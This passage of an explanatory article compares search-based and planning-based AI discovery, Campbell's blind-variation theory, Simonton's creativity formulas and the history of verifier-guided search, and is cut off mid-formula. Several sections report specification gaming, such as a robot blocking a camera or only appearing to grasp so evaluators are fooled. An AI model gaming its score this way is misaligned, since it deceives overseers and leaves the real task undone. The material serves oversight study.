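# Search-and-select discovery and model-based planning in AI: specification gaming and oversight compared

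## What the two kinds of discovery are

Search-and-select and model-based planning are two methods by which an AI system can find something that its designers did not give it, such as a proof, a faster program or a way to move a robot's arm. A search-and-select system produces many candidates, scores each one and keeps the best. A model-based planner uses an internal model of its surroundings to predict the results of its possible actions, then takes the action with the best predicted result. Many current systems do both. Both methods depend on a score that people supplied, and planning also depends on the model's accuracy.

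### The search-and-select loop

In a search system, the generator proposes candidates and the evaluator scores them. Generators differ in how much prior knowledge they use to propose candidates. Some make random changes to existing candidates, while others use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write plausible changes.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses language models to improve computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the puzzle of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible without forming triangles or closed loops of four links. An ordinary search would start from a random network, add or remove a link, and keep the change if it improved the score, which is the number of links minus a penalty for forbidden shapes. AlphaEvolve instead changes programs that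 build such networks or search for them within a fixed time. The system picks some of its better programs, the language model writes altered versions, and the evaluator runs and scores each one. The next round starts from the higher-scoring versions.

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize the same loop in *Organon*. A function f scores every admissible program. Starting from a baseline program x₀, the system makes at most B attempts and returns whichever of x₀, x₁, …, xₙ has the highest score. Along the way, it chooses parents, varies them, evaluates the offspring and decides which survive, while an archive records every candidate with its score and ancestry. Their system, Organon, can rewrite all four procedures as it runs, but the official evaluator f and the budget B stay fixed.

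The results therefore depend heavily on f, which the user usually has to write. In Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer provides the evaluator. Users also describe the problem to AlphaEvolve in ordinary language, which influences what the generator proposes, but AlphaEvolve selects among the proposals using the evaluator's scores. The difficulty of setup depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up each of their mathematical problems. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

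### The planning loop

A planner needs a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. *SAFER*, a study of automated driving (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compares planning to the way an experienced driver imagines the next few seconds before choosing a manoeuvre.

Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, built a planner small enough to follow step by step. Its task is to push a T-shaped block onto a target. At each moment the system takes in an image and the positions of the block and of the agent that pushes it. It then assembles 256 candidate sequences of 12 moves, most of them random variations on a sequence that it already has. The world model predicts the state after every move, and a formula turns the predictions into a cost:

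J = (1/L) Σ [ wₖ · d_T(ŝₖ, g) + 0.05 · d_A(ŝₖ) ]

Here L = 12 is the number of moves, and ŝₖ is the predicted state after move k. d_T is the average distance between the corners of the block and the matching corners of the target g, and d_A is a small penalty for the agent straying from the block. The weight wₖ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so later states count for more. The planner picks the sequence with the lowest value, carries out only its first move, observes the new situation and starts again, which is called replanning.

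This planner also produces many candidates, scores them and keeps the best, so it contains a search, but it differs in where the scoring happens. *Search in territory vs search in map*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with someone who wants to find the rock in a pile that is closest in mass to a reference weight without exceeding it. They could put the rocks on a balance one after another, or weigh them all beforehand, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The comparison procedure can be the same in both cases. According to the post, the spreadsheet can be reused for other questions, but it also introduces its own errors: the scale may drift, a number may get corrupted, or somebody may fetch the wrong rock at the end.

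Some commenters replied that a spreadsheet is physical too and that the difference is one of degree. They have a point, but the distinction is still useful in practice because a search system can test a candidate and discard it if it fails, while a planner acting in the world gets only one path. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a similar line between a process that tries many options, where only the final output matters, and a controller such as a guided missile, for which every decision counts. A chess program fits both categories because it examines a huge number of moves internally and must then play one. Demski adds that a search inside a controller can do only as well as its model allows.

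### One task in both loops

Suppose a robot's owner wants it to clear ten boxes from a floor. At the end of each run, a camera photographs the floor, and software awards one point for every box missing from the picture, whether or not it is still on the floor.

A search system generates 1,000 controllers, which are programs that turn sensor readings into motor commands, and runs each once. Most push a few boxes aside, and the best of those that don't block the camera clears seven. One controller swings the arm up and leaves it in front of the lens, so the picture shows no boxes. The software awards it ten points, and the search keeps it. Nothing in the system had to represent the camera or its purpose, because the search could produce the movement by chance and keep it for its high score.

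A planner can find the same trick by a different method. One of the plans it compares ends with the arm in front of the lens. The world model correctly predicts that the picture will show no boxes. This plan has the highest predicted score, so the planner carries it out and receives ten points.

The planner can also fail for reasons unrelated to the camera. Suppose its world model learned from recordings in which nearly every grasp succeeded, so it predicts that closing the gripper anywhere near a box will lift it. Careful grasps would clear six boxes in the time available, but the model predicts that hasty ones would clear all ten. The planner chooses the hasty grasps, and the gripper misses the boxes. Replanning may not help, because the planner will use the same model and choose the same grasp again.

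| What happens | Predicted score | Score received | Boxes left on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search keeps the controller that blocks the camera | no prediction | 10 | 10 |
| Planner blocks the camera | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planner relies on grasps that miss | 10 | 0 | 10 |

### Specification gaming and model exploitation

Blocking the camera is an example of specification gaming, in which a system meets its specification as written but misses what the author wanted. Many papers call this reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by the time they published *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its score depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

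A real version of the camera trick appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a system that learned from people choosing the better of two short video clips. A robot meant to grasp objects learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

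The missed grasp is an example of model exploitation, in which a plan looks good only because the world model wrongly predicts its result. Pandya measured the gap between predicted and actual progress by replaying the planner's chosen sequences in an exact simulator. Even after the model was trained on a broader set of actions, the sequences were predicted to make an average of 10.9 pixels of progress but made only 1.2. Qu and colleagues explain that such errors do not average out because a planner takes the candidate with the highest predicted value, and where the model is unreliable, that candidate is likely to be one whose value the model overestimates.

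Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give both failures a precise form. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward to expect from policy π, with later rewards counting for less. Take two reward functions, R for what the designer wants and R′ for what the system receives. The pair is hackable if some two policies π and π′ exist for which

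J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π).

In words, the two reward functions disagree about which policy is better. For model exploitation the reward stays the same and the disagreement lies between two transition models, the real one T and the approximate one T′:

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In the box task, reality ranks careful grasping above hasty grasping and the faulty model ranks them the other way round.

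Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show that reward hacking can occur where model exploitation cannot. For example, one reward function might reward pressing a left button and another pressing a right button, whatever state the world is in. They rank the buttons in opposite order, but no error in a world model could change either ranking, because the consequences of a press never affect the reward. But for any case of model exploitation, they can construct a second reward function that makes it a case of reward hacking too. This equivalence is mathematical, and the practical causes still differ. Better predictions would fix the missed grasp but not the camera problem, though they might forecast the blocked picture more accurately.

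Researchers used the terms "model bias" and "compounding error" in the early 2010s, and according to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, "model exploitation" became a standard term only after 2018.

In a simulator, specification gaming can be hard to distinguish from exploitation of a bad model. Krakovna and colleagues count as specification gaming a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The robot did earn its score in the simulator. If someone had built it and sent it outdoors, it presumably would not have moved as predicted, and the same behaviour would look like exploitation of a bad model. The sensible test is whether the simulator's score was the objective, which the robot met, or a forecast of performance elsewhere, which was wrong.

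The camera trick is an example of Goodhart's law: when people make a measure into a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) applies the law to automated research, where benchmarks and scoring functions stand in for scientific progress and a candidate can score well on them without achieving the underlying goal.

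### Where reinforcement learning fits

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more likely. For example, an OpenAI agent began by moving at random and learned to do a backflip, using a reward guided by about 900 human judgements.

This resembles search-and-select, except that a search system typically keeps a set of separate candidates and discards the ones that score poorly, whereas reinforcement learning usually makes many small adjustments to one agent. In the box task, an early, clumsy movement might carry the arm past the lens. The score goes up, training strengthens the movement, and after enough rounds the agent blocks the camera every time. No part of this process has to predict a picture. Qu and colleagues make the same point about driving, where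 an agent without a world model maps what it observes directly to an action and discovers the consequences of bad driving by crashing in simulation.

Demski observes that people now often use reinforcement learning to produce an agent, accepting many poor trials because only the finished agent matters. Used this way, reinforcement learning is effectively search, even when the finished agent plans. In that case, training has favoured whatever scored well in the trials, and the agent's planner then favours whatever its model predicts will score well.

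### What oversight involves

Oversight means that people, or tools working for them, check what a system is doing and can correct or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) base their definition on the same two activities, monitoring and intervening. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

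What people can inspect, when they can inspect it, and how much work it takes are separate questions. The owner of the box-clearing search could inspect the controllers, their scores, the scoring software and recordings of the trials. With a planner, people can also inspect its predictions, if they can read them. Pandya's world model works on strings of 128 numbers, which a separate component has to convert into positions.

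*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) sorts oversight by timing into synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. Watching the robot with a hand on the stop button is synchronous, reviewing the recordings that evening is asynchronous, and setting a rule beforehand that keeps the arm away from the lens is anticipatory.

The work of oversight is easy to underestimate. Watching 1,000 controllers for one minute each would take almost 17 hours. Zhang and colleagues' search for better problem-solving algorithms produced an archive of 414 designs, each scored on 42 objectives, for a total of 17,388 scores. Pandya's planner generates 3,072 predicted states for each move. Human reviewers also tire. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, each with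 a quota of at least five a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

Supervising an AI system can take little human time. OpenAI trained a simulated agent to do a backflip using 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. But the same method also produced a robot that only appeared to grasp an object, even though its evaluators were watching.

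Comparing search with planning therefore means asking what each method exploits when the score, test or world model is wrong, and at which points people can catch the error with the access and time they actually have.

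## Blind variation: how much a system knows before it tries

In the box-clearing example, the search system found the camera trick by chance, while the planner predicted it. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about the same difference in people and animals. Much of the debate concerns "blind variation and selective retention" (BVSR), a theory that the American psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1960. According to Campbell, all new knowledge ultimately comes from trying things without knowing which will work, and keeping the ones that do.

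### Campbell's theory

Campbell compared a modern physicist with a virus-like ancestor. Between the two, living things gained an enormous amount of knowledge about their surroundings without anyone giving it to them. He reasoned that if a step forward had been a wise prediction, the organism would have been using knowledge it already had. A real gain must go beyond what the organism could foresee, and in that sense it is blind. The successful attempts were as blind as the failed ones, and only the environment separated them. Campbell's last paper, published after his death in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), repeats the key passages of the 1960 article.

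The process needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way to preserve and copy the selected ones. Campbell found this pattern in natural selection and trial-and-error learning, and later added the immune system. According to the theory he cites, a toxin causes the body to produce many different molecules, and the body then mass-produces the ones that happen to disable the toxin.

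In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), the psychologist Dean Simonton quotes two things that Campbell meant by "blind". The trials do not depend on the conditions in which they occur, and a correct trial is no more likely to come at one point in the series than at another. Blind trials need not be random. For example, someone who tries every combination of a lock in numerical order is searching blindly in this sense.

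### Planning as a shortcut

People rarely try things blindly when they face a practical problem. Campbell explained this by arguing that the processes that let an organism skip the full round of blind trials are themselves knowledge, which blind trials originally produced. He added that each of these shortcuts still contains some blind variation and selection, which takes the place of physical exploration or of organisms living and dying.

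In a 1995 revision of the theory, Campbell called these shortcuts "vicarious" processes and named vision as the most important. His other examples include exploring with a cane, the echolocation of bats, radar, and creative thought. A ship's radar sends out beams in every direction and gets an echo only where something is in the way, so the ship can detect a rock without hitting it. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, describes a "vicarious selector" as stored knowledge that selects among new trials before the environment can.

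In *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko uses Campbell's approach to explain sudden insight. Between 1913 and 1920 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler gave chimpanzees problems such as using a stick inside the cage to reach a banana outside it. They would often pause and then carry out the whole solution in one go. Chickens that had to walk around a barrier succeeded only when their frantic movements happened to bring them to a spot where they could see the way round. Köhler concluded that the chimpanzees had come to see the situation in a new way, but this leaves open how a brain would know which new way of seeing to produce. Cziko suggests that it produces one after another until it recognizes one that works, so a series of blind trials would take place during the pause. Köhler's observations don't settle whether this explanation is right.

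A planner's hidden trials can be counted. Pandya's block-pushing system uses its world model to reject 255 of 256 candidate sequences before the agent moves. In Campbell's terms, the world model is a vicarious selector. It learned from earlier actions and now replaces trials in the world, so planning is a form of selection inside a model.

Campbell also described how such stand-ins go wrong. For example, a compact flock of birds can return much the same radar echo as an aeroplane. He compared knowledge to a mosaic of a street, in which the size of the stones and the colour of the cement become part of the picture. Smaller stones reduce the distortion but never remove it. The box-clearing planner's overconfidence about grasping is a distortion of this kind.

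Campbell also did not think that selection makes a belief true. He remarked that the scheme of variation, selection and reproduction fitted the Appalachian churches of his own relatives as well as it fitted science. Ideas survive when they meet the criteria used to select them, and accuracy may be only a small part of those criteria. Similarly, in specification gaming, the search keeps the controller that blocks the camera because the scoring software, not the owner, does the selecting.

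Campbell also applied the theory to an early AI program. The Logic Theorist, which Herbert Simon helped create in the 1950s, looked for proofs in logic. It kept steps that made a formula more similar to the target formula and discarded steps that made it less similar. Campbell called this rule a partial truth. The rule saved a great deal of searching, but the program could not find roundabout proofs that begin by moving away from the goal.

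Readers of Campbell disagree about whether such a rule is blind. Bruce Neilson holds that it is, because it might be wrong. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post in reply, argues that the rule only applies knowledge the program already has, and that the blind part is the search among the options the rule leaves. The second reading fits Campbell's text better, since he says that new discoveries must come from blind generation "beyond" what the rule supplies. It also gives a practical way to describe a system, by what its prior knowledge rules out and how it chooses among the remaining options.

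### Where the test happens

Simonton separates external testing from internal testing using two imaginary creatures from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries out actions directly in the world and keeps the ones that work. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests its ideas on an internal picture of the world before acting. Dennett quotes Popper as saying that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

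The box-clearing search is Skinnerian, since it runs each of its 1,000 controllers in the room. The planner is Popperian, since it runs imagined trials in an internal model. Simonton adds that blind variation works in both kinds of creature, and that people often use it to compare internal pictures by checking them against reality. An engineer does this by training several world models and keeping the one that best predicts new recordings, so the model the planner uses has itself been tested against reality.

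Dennett divides these cases by whether the test takes place in the world or in the head, while Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides them by whether the system can discard a failed option. A planner selects among imagined plans, which it can discard, to control a single real course of events, in which it cannot take back a move.

| System | Where it tests options | Can it discard a failure? |
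|---|---|---|
| Search that runs controllers in a room which the owner resets | In the world | Yes |
| Animal learning by trial and error | In the world | No, it lives with the result |
| Planner | In its model | Only while the plan is imaginary |
| Simple guided missile | It corrects its course without comparing plans | No |

The animal's case matters for AI because a search can turn into control without anyone changing the program. Suppose one of the 1,000 controllers smashes the camera. The owner can delete the controller, but the camera stays broken, and every later trial runs without it. The search was safe only as long as somebody could undo its trials. Trials on the open internet or a factory floor may have effects that no reset can reverse.

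### Simonton's formula

Campbell never defined blindness precisely, and he later tried replacing the word with "unjustified", which didn't catch on. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

- p is the probability that the creator produces the idea at the start. An idea that comes to mind at once has p = 1.
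- u is the idea's final utility, for example the share of requirements that it meets. Thomas Edison's lamp filaments had to meet several, and a filament could fail on durability alone.
- v is how much the creator knew about that utility beforehand. It is 0 for complete ignorance, about 0.5 for an educated guess and 1 for full knowledge.

The idea's creativity c and its sightedness s are then

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

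s = p · u · v

An idea's creativity is the product of its originality, usefulness and surprise, so an idea that scores zero on any of them has zero creativity. Simonton's examples of failure are a reinvented wheel, which is not original, a bank safe made of soap bubbles, which is not useful, and a straightforward adaptation of an existing patent, which is not surprising. An idea is fully sighted when the creator produces it immediately because they know it is useful. Blindness is 1 − s, where s is the idea's sightedness.

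Simonton works through an idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, which is unusual, nearly as useful as possible, and backed by a hunch. Its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, or about 0.41. Its sightedness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. Changing only v gives the following:

| Prior knowledge v | Creativity c | Sightedness s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
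| 0.75 | 0.203 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.090 |

Each 0.1 decrease in v raises creativity by 0.081 but blindness by only 0.009. Sightedness stays low because p is low, and is only 0.09 even when the creator knows exactly how useful the idea is. Since s combines how readily an idea comes up with how much the creator knows about it, v is the better measure of how much a system knows before it tries something.

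When v = 1, trial and error is unnecessary. A mathematician who applies the quadratic formula knows that the roots will be right. Knowledge can also keep bad ideas from arising at all. Simonton points out that theoretical physicists automatically ignore hypotheses that would violate the conservation of energy.

Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) propose a related measure, which estimates what people learn from an idea by how much its expected utility changes once it is tried. The two measures differ when somebody is confidently wrong. Simonton's scale for v runs from ignorance to full knowledge and has no separate value for false certainty, whereas the change in expected utility is large when a confident forecast fails.

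Simonton presents the link between creativity and blindness as a matter of logic. It follows from his definitions, because the first formula contains 1 − v and the second contains v. He shows that the link remains if v is left out of both, but it then follows from p in the same way. No experiment could refute such a link. Simonton had earlier made a testable prediction that a creator's ratio of successes to attempts is unrelated to how much they produce. Several studies challenged it, and he now considers it a misleading extension of Campbell, who wrote about single thoughts and not finished works. The formulas are still useful as definitions, but whether knowing less helps anyone find better ideas is an empirical question.

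### The objections of Gabora and Kronfeldner

Simonton used Pablo Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as a case study of blind variation. Liane Gabora (2013) objects that the sketches were never a set Picasso could select from. She argues that each sketch changed the standards by which he judged the next, so they did not compete as animals of one generation do. In Gabora's view, a creator hones an idea rather than picking it from a collection.

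In his response, Simonton concedes that he was wrong to call the theory Darwinian and to equate blind with random, since Campbell's article did neither and didn't even cite Darwin. Without the comparison to biology, the sketches no longer have to form a generation. Simonton also defines u as the utility when the creator fixes the final product, so earlier changes of standard do not affect it. But this answers only part of the objection, because if Picasso's standards were still forming as he drew, v would have to measure his knowledge of a standard that did not yet exist.

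How strongly Gabora's objection applies to AI search depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In Organon, the official evaluator stays fixed, so the candidates do compete under one standard. The experts who worked with AlphaEvolve, however, spent months discovering constraints they had not known they needed. Their standards developed in response to what the system produced, much as Picasso's did.

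The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues that creative variation is guided and therefore not blind. As Simonton reports, she starts from evolutionary biology, where a mutation counts as directed if it is more likely than the reverse mutation, and more likely because it makes the organism fitter. By this standard, a composer who tries a chord because it sounds promising is not working blindly.

Simonton calls this the solution to the problem, although it came from a critic. Simonton's own definition of sightedness also requires an idea to be probable, useful and known to be useful. Guidance is then a matter of degree. The composer has a hunch, so v is between 0 and 1, and the composer can still learn something by playing the chord. Simonton denies that the theory ever made expertise or deliberate effort irrelevant.

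Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* offers another reply in support of Campbell. It grants that people usually have expectations about what will work, but postulates that all such guidance can be traced back to earlier trial and error. That may be right, but it concerns where knowledge came from and does not answer Kronfeldner's point about the present. A language model that proposes changes to a program is far less blind than random mutation, whatever the history of its training text.

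### Withholding information from AI scientists

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the theory using "AI scientists", systems in which a language model proposes a method for a research problem and then writes the code for it. Such systems normally receive the full problem description at the start. The researchers suspected that this ties the systems to familiar methods, so they withheld part of the description from the model proposing the method but gave all of it to the model writing the code.

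The experiment covered five language models and 12 tasks, which ranged from single-cell biology and spacecraft trajectories to machine learning and the forecasting of brain activity. Another model, Claude Opus 5, wrote summaries of each problem at different levels of detail. To measure how much a summary I revealed about the full description S, the researchers calculated

inf(I) = H(S) − H(S | I),

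where H(S) is the number of bits that a language model needs to encode the description without help, and H(S | I) is the number it needs after reading the summary. Each model produced 112 proposals for each task at each level.

Xu and colleagues adapted each part of Simonton's formula to score the proposals. For originality, a language model grouped proposals that expressed the same idea. The researchers then used a logarithmic scale, because almost every idea scores as original on a linear one. An idea that appears ten times among 112 proposals would score 0.91 on a linear scale, but scores 0.51 on theirs. For utility, they ran each proposal's code and divided its improvement over a baseline by the largest improvement any proposal achieved. For non-obviousness, which is 1 − v, a language model read the full problem and the idea and judged how strongly existing knowledge suggested that the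 idea would work.

They compared the method with the same prompt plus the full description, and with three other prompts from earlier work. The first two columns give the average for the best 1% of proposals, and the last two give the average for all proposals.

| Method | Creativity | Utility | Originality | Non-obviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.955 | 0.713 |
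| Full information | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.926 | 0.609 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.429 | 0.508 | 0.914 | 0.492 |
| Cross-domain search | 0.369 | 0.531 | 0.871 | 0.263 |
| No-domain search | 0.117 | 0.530 | 0.598 | 0.104 |

Withholding information made the ideas less obvious by 0.104, several times the standard errors of 0.012 and 0.015. The evidence that it made the best ideas more useful is weaker. Utility rose from 0.524 to 0.571, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the ranges overlap. The ranges for creativity also overlap. These results are uncertain partly because the best 1% of 112 proposals is about one proposal.

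The no-domain prompt (bottom row of the table) produced mostly obvious ideas, yet its best ones were about as useful as those from the full-information prompt. Across all five methods, utility ranged only from 0.508 to 0.571, while non-obviousness varied almost sevenfold. On these tasks, choosing obvious ideas would have reduced performance little or not at all.

The other half of the method is a vicarious selector, a language model that screens proposals before anyone runs their code. Xu and colleagues trained it on 40,733 earlier proposals for the same tasks and their results, so that it learned to rank the top 5% above the others. They then had it screen 5,783 new proposals. When it discarded the lower-ranked half, it kept 82% of the most useful proposals. Models without this training did much worse, even when the researchers showed them four similar proposals and their results.

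Combining the limited descriptions with the screening improved SimpleTES, an existing AI-scientist system, on all five tasks tested. One of the resulting programs detects anomalies in tables of data. It combines two measures of abnormality that often conflict, using an idea from the physics of an unusual kind of superconductor in which mismatched particles still form pairs. It scored 0.679, compared with 0.629 for the best program from SimpleTES alone and 0.491 for the strongest standard method.

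### What the creator knows and what an overseer knows

Simonton stresses that all three numbers in his formula are subjective and that the individual creator alone decides their values. An overseer may know more or less than the system, so the formula doesn't support the conclusion that blind systems produce more surprising results and are therefore harder to oversee.

In the camera trick, suppose the search had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the controller that blocks the lens, and no information about what it would score. If the software's score sets the utility, then p = 0.001, u = 1 and v = 0, so the creativity is 0.999 and the sightedness is 0. The planner predicted the blocked picture correctly, so v = 1 and the creativity is 0. If it was also certain to come up with the plan, the sightedness is 1. The formula therefore puts the same trick at opposite ends of the scale, although the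 owner finds the same ten boxes on the floor and may be equally surprised both times. If the owner judges the utility instead, u = 0, so creativity and sightedness are both 0.

An overseer's foresight needs a v separate from the system's. A robotics engineer who remembers that OpenAI's robot only appeared to grasp an object might expect the camera trick from either system, but a new owner might not expect it at all. Xu and colleagues came close to measuring an overseer's foresight, because their v comes from a judge who has read the whole problem, not from the model that had the idea. They also asked five researchers with PhD-level expertise to rate 150 successful proposals on a scale from 1 to 5, without telling them which method had produced each one. Proposals from the blind-variation method averaged 3.64 for non-obviousness, against 2.97 for analogical reasoning. So in this experiment,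 keeping the generator partly blind made the results harder for people to foresee. The human ratings agreed only moderately with the automatic ones, with a correlation of 0.56.

A result that nobody could foresee may still be easy to check. Few reviewers would have thought of applying superconductivity to anomaly detection, but anyone with the program and the test data can rerun it and confirm the score. They would still have to ask whether the test data represent the anomalies that matter to them, and the program's origin in physics doesn't affect how hard that is to answer. The planner's hasty grasps are the reverse case. Closing a gripper near a box is an ordinary idea that a reviewer could easily approve, but only a trial or a better model would reveal that the gripper misses.

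A planner uses its prior knowledge to forecast what will happen before it acts, so overseers can compare the forecast with the outcome. Pandya could measure how far the chosen sequences fell short only because the planner had predicted their results. A blind search makes no forecast, so its overseers have to work from the candidates, the scores and the test itself.

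## How verifier-guided search works and how it developed

Verifier-guided search is search-and-select with a computer program as the evaluator. Because no person has to judge each candidate, the system can test thousands or millions of them. Researchers have used the method since the 1950s. Early generators followed hand-written rules, later ones made random changes, and many current ones are language models.

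### The Logic Theorist and DENDRAL

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist (1956) to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a book on the logical foundations of mathematics. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. The program worked backwards, so to prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and tried to prove A. The proof was complete when a goal exactly matched an axiom or an earlier theorem.

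The Logic Theorist generated steps using a few rules of logic and tested them by comparing formulas. Newell, Shaw and Simon contrasted this with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which writes out every possible proof from the axioms, shortest first, until one proves the right theorem. The Logic Theorist's search was much less blind because it tried only steps that could lead to its goal, and it discarded many of those using the similarity rule that Campbell called a partial truth.

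DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and others began at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. Its designers called their method plan-generate-test. In the planning stage, the program applied rules from expert chemists to the spectrum to list the groups of atoms that the molecule had to contain or could not contain. The generator then produced the structures that fitted those lists, without repeats. Finally, the program predicted the spectrum of each structure and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the real spectrum.

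In DENDRAL, "plan" meant narrowing down the candidates, not choosing actions by their predicted consequences. The narrowing was essential because even a simple hydrocarbon with 20 carbon atoms can have 366,319 different structures. The program used chemical knowledge to rule out most candidates in advance, and its generator worked through the rest systematically. DENDRAL's test was weaker than the Logic Theorist's because it relied on a model of how molecules break apart, and if that model was wrong, the program could rank the wrong structure first.

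### Genetic algorithms and genetic programming

John Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) described the genetic algorithm, a generator that needs no expert knowledge. Each candidate is a string of symbols, often zeros and ones, and a fitness function scores it. Strings with high scores are more likely to become parents. The algorithm makes children by joining part of one parent to part of another (crossover) and by changing a few symbols at random (mutation).

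John Koza's *Genetic Programming* (1992) applied the same idea to computer programs. Koza represented each program as a tree of operations, so that crossover could swap a branch of one program for a branch of another. For example, swapping the x·x in x·x + 1 with the (x − 2) in 3·(x − 2) gives (x − 2) + 1 and 3·(x·x). Both children are valid formulas, but nothing in the swap makes either of them likely to be useful.

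Each change is therefore almost completely blind. The search as a whole is less blind, because the population keeps programs that passed earlier tests and uses them as parents. But most random changes to a working program make it worse, so the search has to test many children to find a few improvements.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Language models could propose changes that were more likely to work. In *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026) credit Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) with reviving interest in evolutionary search by using a language model to make the mutations.

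One problem researchers gave FunSearch was to find large cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three on a line. The grid has three positions along each dimension. The researchers wrote a program that builds a set one point at a time, and FunSearch changed only the function that decides which points to try first. The prompt showed the language model two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, and the model wrote the next version. The evaluator ran the program, checked the set for lines and counted its points. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

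The language model could write sensible code and was given two scored examples, so its proposals were far less random than Koza's swaps. It still could not predict which version would score best, and a run used around a million samples.

AlphaEvolve (2025) uses stronger language models than FunSearch and gives them more information about the problem. It can change whole programs of several hundred lines, rather than a single short function, and often needs only thousands of samples. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969, was 49.

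### One generation of AlphaEvolve

Another of AlphaEvolve's problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, so that no circles overlap and their radii add up to as much as possible. Each candidate is a program that outputs the position and radius of every circle. One generation goes as follows:

1. AlphaEvolve samples a parent program from its archive, along with a few other programs as inspiration. High-scoring programs are more likely to be parents, but weaker ones get some chances too, because they may contain a useful idea.
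2. It builds a prompt. One part is the fixed description of the task. The other part changes from round to round and includes the sampled programs, their scores and feedback from earlier tests.
3. A language model edits the parent, usually by naming passages of code to replace and supplying the replacements.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, checks that the circles fit in the square without overlapping, and adds up their radii. When tests are expensive, it can start with easy ones and drop programs that fail.
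5. AlphaEvolve adds the program and its score to the archive, where it may become a parent in a later generation.

In pseudocode, the loop is:

```
archive = [(start_program, evaluate(start_program))]

while budget remains:
    parents = sample(archive)
    prompt  = task_description + parents + scores + feedback
    child   = language_model(prompt)
    score   = evaluate(child)
    archive = update(archive, child, score)

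return the highest-scoring program in archive
```

AlphaEvolve raised the best known total for the circle problem from 2.634 to 2.635. The language model does not change during this loop. Any information the search yields about the problem is stored in the archive and reaches the model only through the prompt.

The sampling rule in the first step has a large effect on the search. Greedy selection, which always chooses the best program, can trap the search near one solution, while choosing at random wastes effort on poor programs. Leleu and colleagues mixed the two, choosing by performance 85% of the time and at random otherwise.

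They also built a system that learns which ideas tend to work. A language model lists the concepts in each program, such as a particular way of arranging circles. The system divides the archive into good and bad programs at a threshold score, then gives each possible parent the weight

w(b) = p₊(b) / p₋(b),

where b is the parent's set of concepts, p₊(b) is the estimated probability of that set among the good programs, and p₋(b) is the same for the bad ones. If a set of concepts is four times as likely among good programs as among bad ones, its weight is 4. This rule found better solutions than greedy or random selection for the same number of rounds. According to Leleu and colleagues, most of the gain came from learning which concepts to avoid.

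### Rewarding difference: novelty search

All these systems keep candidates that score well, on the assumption that a better score means the search is closer to a solution. That assumption is wrong for some problems, which researchers call deceptive. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated robots in a maze. Their hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot stuck behind a wall there scored well, even though the route to the goal first led away from it.

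Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores progress and rewards robots for doing something different. The novelty of a robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

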